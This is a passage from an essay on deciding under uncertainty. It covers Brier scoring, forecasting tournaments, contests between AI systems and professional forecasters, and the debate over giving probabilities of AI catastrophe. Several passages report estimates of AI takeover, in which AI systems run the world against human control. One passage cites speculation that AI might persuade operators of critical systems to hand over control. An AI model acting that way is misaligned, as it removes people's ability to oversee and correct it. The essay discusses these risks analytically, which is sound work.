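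A defender can insist that the past matters, because the first person had a plan and the second did not. People often think they have reason to finish what they started. But this reply resembles Hanany and Klibanoff's answer about the urn and has the same weakness. The defender can also deny that a bad pair of choices must contain a bad choice. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), Susanna Rinard held that an act is definitely wrong only if every member of the committee condemns it. All of them condemn rejecting both bets, but they disagree about which one the person should have accepted, so there may be no definite answer to that. This keeps the verdict Elga wanted without an exact probability, but it gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to accept bet A.

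Elga's two bets together produce a certain gain because, like Raiffa's, each wins when the other loses. The merchant of 1937 has no such pair of bets, so he can refuse to settle on a probability of war without giving up a certain gain.

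## Grading forecasts of events that happen once

Ramsey, Savage and Elga all asked whether a person's choices are consistent with each other, not whether the person's probabilities are related to what happens. In the 1920s nobody had records that could show whether people can assign accurate probabilities to one-off events. Psychologists have since collected such records by asking thousands of people for the probabilities of hundreds of different events, then waiting to see which ones happened.

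### Scoring one forecaster

A single forecast shows very little. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) points out that if an analyst gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance and the candidate loses, the analyst may have judged badly or just been unlucky. Many forecasts together are more informative, and they are usually graded with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average squared difference between these values and the forecasts. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

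Suppose a forecaster answers these five questions:

| Question | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the prime minister resign this year? | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| Will China's economy grow faster than expected? | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| Will the rebels sign a ceasefire by June? | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| Will North Korea test a nuclear bomb by June? | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| Will a clash at sea kill anyone by December? | 0.2 | yes | 0.64 |

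The errors add up to 1.14, so the score is 1.14/5, or about 0.23. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did only slightly better than someone with no opinion.

Scoring forecasts by their squared errors gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event to degree 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 1 would raise the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. The underwriters Keynes described had no such reason to be honest, since their rates depended on what customers would pay.

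Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their forecasts imply. For example, about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance should happen. In the table, one of the two events with a forecast of 0.2 happened, but two cases are far too few to judge calibration.

Calibration isn't enough either. Suppose that 30 out of 100 events happen. Anna gives every event a probability of 0.3, so she is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Ben gives 0.6 to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 0.1 to the other 60, of which 6 happen. He is perfectly calibrated too, but he gets a better score, 0.15, because he separates likely events from unlikely ones. Researchers call this ability resolution.

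### Knight's objection, met halfway

Knight said that nobody could find a group of similar cases for a decision such as a factory extension, though he noticed that one man's judgments might serve as a group. Ben's forty forecasts of 0.6 are a group of this kind. The events may have nothing in common except the number Ben gave them, but anyone can check that 24 of the 40 happened. An insurer who had trusted Ben and sold a £100 policy on each event for £60 would have collected £2,400 and paid out the same amount. Ben's judgment would have made forty events that nobody could classify almost as insurable as Knight's champagne bottles.

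But the frequency describes Ben's forecasting, not the events. Anna gave 0.3 to the same forty events and is just as well calibrated. If the evidence about one of them supports a single correct probability, we can't use calibration to determine whether it is 0.3 or 0.6. Ben's number is more useful, but somebody with better information might give thirty of the forty events 0.7 and the other ten 0.3, and also be perfectly calibrated. A good record therefore doesn't refute Keynes's claim about what the evidence supports.

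A forecaster's record also helps readers judge the next forecast only if the new question resembles the old ones in the ways that made them easy or hard for that forecaster.

### The geopolitical tournaments

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, paid for a series of forecasting tournaments on world politics from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could revise them until the question closed. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

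The researchers assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. They also took the top 2 per cent of forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, and put them together in teams of twelve for the second. Mellers and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Halving their second-year averages to match the scale above gives:

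| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Training, working in teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Months before the outcome was known, untrained people barely beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. The superforecasters did far better from the start. Their results didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had merely been lucky in the first. Some of their lead probably came from working with other good forecasters and from effort, since they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in the ordinary teams.

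Most forecasters were fairly well calibrated but somewhat overconfident. They did worst when they felt certain. When people forecast 100 per cent early in the life of a question, they were right only about 70 per cent of the time.

Forecasters who used good methods were still sometimes surprised. One question asked whether anyone would die in a confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, roughly how often such deaths had occurred in four-month periods, and lowered the figure as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone. One miss is no evidence against them, since events with a 20 per cent chance should sometimes happen. The case also shows that forecasters of "unique"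 events often begin with a frequency, as an insurer would.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes a group of 743 of the volunteers as above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

### How exact can a forecast usefully be?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman and colleagues tell this story to show the harm vague words can do. Many analysts still defend such words, arguing that numbers would be arbitrary and that nobody can say what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 one.

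Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which 1,832 people had made on 380 questions. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and measured how much worse the Brier score became. With three categories, for example, everything above two-thirds becomes 0.833. They also tried the seven official phrases of American intelligence, in which "even chance" covers 45 to 55 per cent. The average losses were:

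| | Original score | Seven phrases | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their forecasts were so accurate to begin with. Someone who gives a probability of 0.02 to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding 0.02 to 0.25, the middle of the lower half of the probability scale, raises the error to 0.0625, about 156 times as large, although 0.25 is not a serious mistake. Superforecasters' median losses were smaller, at 55 per cent with three categories and 142 per cent with two.

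This is good evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary, because rounding arbitrary numbers would do no harm. It is weaker evidence for quoting single percentages. Most forecasters lost less than 1 per cent when their numbers were rounded to the seven phrases, and even the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about eleven levels of probability. The researchers also didn't test forecasts made in words from the start, which is not quite the same as rounding numbers.

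The benefit of precision was least certain for very low and very high probabilities. Across all forecasters, rounding probabilities below about 15 per cent or above about 85 per cent made scores worse on average but slightly better at the median. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median score. The superforecasters' probabilities remained informative even in these ranges, but few people who estimate the probability of a catastrophe have a comparable record.

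Friedman and colleagues quote Keynes's "We simply do not know" as the view they are testing, and accept that such forecasts may not be scientific in his sense. Their result doesn't depend on whether they are, because a number without a scientific basis can still contain information that people lose by leaving it out. But the average forecast in their data was made 76 days before its question closed, whereas Keynes was writing about the price of copper in twenty years.

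### Professionals and machines

Software can now make forecasts of this kind about as well as people can. Since 2024, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The questions include how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A head-to-head score of zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, it scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, though people still took the top four individual places.

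A difference that small could easily be luck, but Metaculus rightly warns that this doesn't prove a tie. Two forecasters can also be about equally accurate on average and still disagree about nearly every event, as Ramsey's theory allows. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the AI systems offset this by outscoring them by larger margins on some of the others.

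The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, using its own benchmark and human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The company has an interest in the answer, but it fairly points out that all the questions in the Metaculus contests are short-term.

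### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

Long-term questions are harder to use because the results arrive so late. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that tournaments fit the subject badly for this reason. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute tried one anyway. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. Their median estimates for 2100 were:

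| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts on AI gave the figure of 3 per cent, which is about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Hardly anyone changed their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, since no result would prove them wrong for decades. Selection may also matter, as about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

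The way researchers ask the question may matter even more. In a survey of the public from the same project, discussed in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Ramsey expected different ways of measuring a belief to give slightly different answers, but a difference this large suggests that many of these people had no settled degree of belief to measure. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament didn't test this.

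The researchers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. By mid-2025 they could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk. Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change.

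Both groups underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters, who gave a 2.3 per cent chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6 per cent, and it happened that July. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. This favours the experts only slightly, because the four measures probably rose for the same reasons and so are not four independent tests. Someone who is right about how fast AI improves could also be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

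The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. For now, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists how to extend track records to distant questions as an open problem.

### One in a thousand

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another gives each 1 in 10,000. If the first is right, there is still a 90 per cent chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second gets a slightly better score. At 1 in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one disaster. Seismologists have enough cases because they can divide a region into thousands of small cells. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses between 2,000 and 20,000 cells in its simulations for events with a probability of 0.001. Forecasts that AI will cause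 a disaster for civilisation can't be graded this way, because there is only one civilisation to observe.

*The problem with the Brier score* describes a further weakness of the score for rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent, a forecast of 0 is wrong by 0.01 and a forecast of 3 per cent is wrong by 0.02, so the forecast of 0 has the better expected score. But someone who believed the forecast of 0 would pay nothing to prevent the disaster, however much damage it could do. A logarithmic score avoids this because its penalty is infinite if an event forecast at 0 happens. That is too severe for ordinary use, because 19 per cent of the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied were exactly 0 or 1, and they had to change these before applying the rule.

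If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts of extinction. If anyone is alive in 2101 to score the forecasts for 2100, extinction will not have happened, and a forecast of 0.38 per cent will score better than one of 3 per cent, whichever was the better judgment in 2022. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore say 0, whatever he believes, so the scoring rule no longer gives forecasters a reason to be honest.

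The tournament's organisers tried to address this problem by also rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would say. The people who predicted this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But this method resembles Keynes's competition to pick the prettiest faces, and a group can agree about a danger and still be wrong.

Another approach is to look for earlier signs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The answers will show who forecast the 2030 questions better, but nobody has a track record in judging how far they should change an estimate for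 2100.

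## Declining to give a probability of AI catastrophe

Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped invent training AI on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he wrote then of a "meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of AI, and said the industry was not on track to reduce it to "an acceptable level". In November he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their goals and nobody could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant, but called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

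A week later a podcaster asked him about the risk over the next year alone. He said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A risk of 10 per cent a year comes to 27 per cent over three years, while an even chance over three years requires about 21 per cent a year. The two statements can be consistent, because the even chance assumed that nobody would slow down and the 10 per cent didn't. His answer is also vague, since 4 per cent is closer to 1 by subtraction but closer to 10 by ratio.

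Others have given numbers for slightly different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent (Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). He was worried partly because the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything (quoted in The State of AI). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

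Anthropic's prospectus for investors, published in October 2026, described the risk of AI catastrophe without giving a probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played it down. Officers and directors have to sign such a document, so the lack of a number in it doesn't mean that nobody at the company has an estimate.

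The International AI Safety Report, which a group of governments set up, also gives no probability. Its February 2026 edition says that some experts think loss of control is implausible and others think it is likely enough to deserve attention. It lists the lack of uncertainty estimates among the gaps in the evidence. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* included assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

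The most detailed case for doing without a number comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They and other critics give four reasons, which are easy to run together:

- There are no similar cases to count, as Knight said of the factory extension.
- The evidence is too thin or too vague to support a number, as Keynes said of a European war.
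- The evidence supports only a range, like the sets of reasonable probabilities in Ellsberg's rule.
- A number would mislead the public.

### No similar cases

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimate might vary by 20 per cent or so depending on which drivers the insurer counts. Political events are harder to group. Tetlock pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Like Knight, they regard the difference between car accidents, political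 events and AI catastrophe as one of degree.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a catastrophe and how often one that size should hit. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing similar for AI. Some researchers have estimated when very capable AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption doesn't help predict whether people could control it.

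A forecaster can answer by dividing the catastrophe into steps and looking for evidence on each. Christiano thinks there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. At that pace he puts the risk of a takeover well above 10 per cent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must put the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists well above 30 per cent, because a third of 30 per cent is 10 per cent. He has some evidence for the first step. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. For the second step he argues, for example, that companies' security is weak and that they may not notice when things start to go wrong. But he has no past cases of superintelligence to count, and Narayanan and Kapoor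 doubt that anyone can estimate this step.

Breaking the problem up therefore gives a better-informed estimate without turning the uncertainty into a risk in Knight's sense. Christiano having an estimate anyway would not have surprised Knight, who thought people in business formed them constantly. Narayanan and Kapoor also largely accept that unique events can have probabilities, but they object that the existing estimates for AI are unreliable.

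### Would an insurer cover it?

Knight's theory suggests a practical test, because insurers should be unwilling to cover losses whose rate nobody knows. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. That problem comes from the size of the loss and could arise even if everyone knew the odds.

Suppose 10,000 firms each buy $10,000 of cover against AI failures, and each has a known 1 in 100 chance of a loss in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or $1 million. If all the firms use the same AI model, and it fails either for all of them or for none, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average is still $1 million a year, but an insurer with reserves of $5 million can't safely sell the policies.

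An insurer that excludes AI losses may therefore be worried about an unknown rate, about many claims arriving together, or about moral hazard. Only the unknown rate would support Knight. Better evidence for him would be insurers refusing to cover a new kind of AI failure even when the possible losses were small and unconnected, then covering it once they had enough claims to estimate how often it happens. An insurer's willingness to cover AI losses wouldn't prove that the risk was measurable either, as the example of Lloyd's shows. The test doesn't apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or to pay.

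### Too little evidence for a number

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the spread of answers in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. The written explanations contained much speculation, for example that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or instead look for resources in space and leave the earth alone.

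Experts could disagree this much even if the evidence supported a particular number, since some of them may have judged the evidence badly. But Keynes could fairly ask how anyone would find that number. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster who had a model would still have to account for the probability that the model was wrong, and couldn't get that probability from the model itself.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, thinks the event is too vague. He describes risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He argues that "AI" doesn't specify a hazard, and he can't think what outcome would be "similarly bad" to extinction. This is a fair criticism of many surveys and headlines, but people can fix the problem by saying what they mean, as Christiano did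 with "takeover". Christiano's figures are not directly comparable with Hubinger's, because people might survive a takeover.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the definition also leaves out what people do to prevent a catastrophe, which affects its probability. Climate researchers can at least ask what would happen if nobody cut emissions. It is harder to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI, because companies have commercial reasons to make their products controllable. Forecasters can again fix the problem by stating the condition. Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumed development at full speed, and he hoped that governments would make the true chance lower.

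The strongest reply to this refusal comes from Keynes's own theory. Even when the evidence supports no exact number, it may support comparisons and limits. Amodei makes such a comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that we are "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Narayanan and Kapoor make comparisons too. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That implies a threshold of about 0.015 per cent, or roughly 1 in 6,700. They were explaining how to use the word rather than giving their own estimate, but it is hard to see how the label could be useful to people who had no idea whether the risk was above or below that threshold.

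They also argue that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Another commenter asked how they could know this if the evidence was so poor. In principle they could, since Keynes allowed comparisons without numbers, but such comparisons can fail when the evidence points both ways, as it did for his walker. Restrictions might give researchers more time to learn how to control AI, but they might also let a less careful developer catch up. Christiano is concerned with both effects. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, because if they tried to slow down later, a rival could steal the results and get ahead. Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support a number should be almost as hesitant to say which effect is larger.

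### Only a range

Narayanan and Kapoor are sure that no forecaster has a precise estimate for something as uncertain as extinction from AI. Amodei implicitly concedes this by giving a range, 10 to 25 per cent. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) wrote that extinction "could be more likely than not", which seems to describe only the top of a range.

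Whether a range of probabilities is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. Suppose someone thinks that anything from 1 to 10 per cent is reasonable. A precaution that is worthwhile at 0.1 per cent is worthwhile anywhere in this range, and one that is worthwhile only above 20 per cent isn't worthwhile anywhere in it. The range is a problem only for precautions whose threshold falls inside it, such as one that is worthwhile only above 5 per cent. A single number would settle those cases, but if it were chosen arbitrarily, the decision would be arbitrary too.

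A more technical reply is that the person should take an average. Suppose a forecaster considers 0.1, 1 and 20 per cent equally plausible. The average is about 7 per cent, and a follower of Savage would act on it. But the average depends almost entirely on the highest figure. If the forecaster changes 20 per cent to 10, the average falls to 3.7 per cent, while the middle figure remains 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules reward people for reporting the average, although the middle figure may be closer to what we ordinarily mean by a belief. Averaging also requires the forecaster to say how plausible each figure is. Someone who holds only a range has no such weights, so anyone who tells them to average is assuming something they deny.

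### Numbers that mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of these forecasts in public policy. They have no objection to the forecasts as academic work, and accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers. But a government that restricts what people can do must justify itself to them, and it can't do so with a number that its source can't explain. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby has no such duty. Because people usually expect a probability to come from some method, a guess expressed as a percentage may persuade them more than it should. It may also convey little, as Khan's 15 per cent shows, because experts express a vague fear as a number and a policymaker who reads it is left with a vague feeling, possibly a different one.

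They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. They add that logarithmic scoring heavily penalises underestimating rare events, which should push an uncertain forecaster towards the top of the range, although nobody could apply the penalty after an extinction.

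Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues more broadly that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. This objection applies equally to warnings that give no probability, and it would be a reason to talk about something else even if the estimates were sound.

But words mislead too, as "a fair chance" misled President Kennedy. Someone told only that a takeover was a "high risk" could not have known whether Christiano meant 10 per cent or 50. After he gave rough figures, people could at least ask how they fitted together and what he assumed. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people track who forecasts AI progress well.

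Narayanan and Kapoor had tried to show that a record of this kind can't expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that he never goes below 1 per cent, so he is wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. On average, G's Brier score is worse by about 0.0000003. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F would come out ahead.

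The figure of a trillion forecasts depends heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions, because luck then affects each of them separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts should be enough. That is still far more than anyone could collect about civilisational disasters, so the conclusion still holds.

The argument about authority is weaker than the argument from public justification. People who publish a number can explain how they reached it, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament's organisers for doing so. The argument that a government must justify restrictions to people who reasonably reject its estimate is harder to answer. But a government that lets companies build whatever they like because the danger seems remote also relies on a belief that reasonable people reject.

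### Ten tickets and nine hundred

Someone who won't state a probability still has to make choices, and Savage's box of tickets is one way to find out what those choices imply. Suppose an official declines to say how likely it is that AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people by the end of 2030. We offer her a choice between a bet on the disaster and a bet on drawing a winning ticket from the box, with the same prize payable at the end of that year. We then vary the number of winning tickets until she doesn't care which bet she has.

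| Bet | She finds it as good as a draw from 1,000 tickets with |
|---|---|
| £100 if the disaster happens | 10 winning tickets |
| £100 if it doesn't happen | 900 winning tickets |

Someone with a single probability *p* of disaster would value the two bets at 1,000*p* and 1,000(1 − *p*) tickets, which add up to 1,000. The official's answers add up to only 910, so no single probability fits both. Her first answer implies a 1 per cent chance of disaster (10/1,000), while her second implies a 10 per cent chance, because it puts the chance of no disaster at 90 per cent.

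Her answers make sense if she considers any probability of disaster from 1 to 10 per cent reasonable and judges each bet by its worst case. When a bet pays her if the disaster happens, the worst case is a probability of 1 per cent. When she loses money if it happens, the worst case is 10 per cent. She has therefore revealed a range of 1 to 10 per cent without stating any probability.

That conclusion assumes she follows the worst-case rule. If she instead follows Ellsberg's rule, with a best estimate of 2 per cent, a confidence of ½ in that estimate and a range from 0 to 18 per cent, she values the bet on the disaster at (½ × 2) + (½ × 0) = 1 per cent and the bet against it at (½ × 98) + (½ × 82) = 90 per cent. Her answers are the same, but her range is twice as wide. The bets show that she isn't acting on a single probability, but the limits we infer depend on which rule we think she follows.

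Real decisions reveal less, because a government gets only one chance to choose and nobody offers it the opposite bet. Suppose a pause in AI development would do 1 unit of harm, a catastrophe would do 100, and a pause would halve *p*, the chance of a catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile if ½ × *p* × 100 is at least 1, that is, if *p* is at least 2 per cent. The government's choice therefore shows only whether it acts as if *p* is above or below 2 per cent.

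The bound depends on how much of the danger the government thinks a pause would remove. If it thinks a pause would remove only a tenth, the bound is 10 per cent. If it agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that restrictions make things worse, refusing to pause implies no upper bound. Similarly, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends dealing with more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. That ranking may reflect a belief that extinction is unlikely, or only that money spent on other harms does more good.

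### Prizes after a catastrophe

Like the merchant's bets on war, the official's tickets may mislead us about her beliefs, because £100 might buy very little after a disaster. Suppose another official gives the disaster a probability of 10 per cent, and £100 would be worth only a tenth as much to him if it happened. A bet that pays £100 if the disaster happens is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of an ordinary £100. A sure £100 is worth (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.91, because the disaster might reduce its value too. He therefore finds the bet as good as holding 0.01/0.91 of the tickets, or about 11 in 1,000, and we would wrongly conclude that he thinks the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent.

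He would value the bet against the disaster at 0.9/0.91, or about 989 tickets, so his two answers add up to 1,000. A fall in the value of money can therefore make a probability look too low, but it can't explain the 90 tickets missing from the first official's answers. Those need another explanation, such as a range of probabilities.

The method fails completely for extinction because nobody would be left to spend the prize. A bet on extinction is therefore worth no tickets and a bet against it is worth all 1,000, whether the person thinks the chance is one in a million or one in two. Ramsey tried to avoid such problems by using a proposition the person was neutral about, or by adjusting the prizes to make up for the difference, but nobody is neutral about extinction and no prize could make up for it.

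One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. She could take £100 now and promise to repay a larger sum in four years if the world is still there. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, she would ordinarily repay about £122. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will never have to repay, she should be willing to promise £122/0.9, or about £135. But someone who gave catastrophe no chance and was willing to borrow at 8 per cent would promise about £136. To infer her probability from the loan, we would have to know what interest she would pay if she weren't worried about AI, and whether the worry had made her keener to spend money soon.

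### Is doing nothing a neutral choice?

People can decline to give a number and still take the danger seriously. In September 2026 the British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes his letter, in which he described a debate that ran from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in." The "either way" can't be quite right, since a treaty would be wasted effort if the danger were certainly hype. Jones must think the danger is likely enough to justify the effort, which implies a lower bound on his probability, though he didn't say what it was.

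Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend doing nothing either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (the institute has no connection with Frank Knight), they again declined to quantify the risks, and proposed that governments make society more resilient and try to reduce the uncertainty. In 2024 they had written that policies should suit a range of estimates and be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The following values show what this rule can exclude:

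| | Danger negligible | Danger high |
|---|---|---|
| Better defences against hacking | +2 | +10 |
| Compulsory pause | −1 | +100 |

The pause fails their test because it does harm if the danger is negligible. But if *q* is the probability that the danger is high, the pause has the higher expected value when 100*q* − (1 − *q*) is greater than 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above about 3 per cent. On these values, a government that follows the test acts as if *q* is below about 3 per cent, even if it refuses to estimate *q*. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the +100, since they think restrictions raise the danger, but that claim about the effects of a pause needs evidence whether or not anyone estimates *q*. One of their readers suggested adding a second test, that a policy should also be helpful if the risk is high.

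Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They took this further in May 2026 in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with them, summarises three of their objections: such interventions respond to anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. These are good political reasons for caution about emergency powers, but they don't reduce the danger. Waiting for demonstrated harm works best when small harms come before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accordingly rejects giving "speculative" risks lower priority as a group.

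It is unclear what doing nothing means. For a legislature, it means passing no new law, but companies will then go on building more powerful systems. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On that view, each new system is the change that somebody has to justify. *Radical Optionality* argues, more mildly, that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, and that delay is also risky.

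If a government puts the probability of AI catastrophe at between 1 and 10 per cent, and a pause is worthwhile only above 2 per cent, then under Bewley's rule the government would neither introduce a pause nor lift one already in force.
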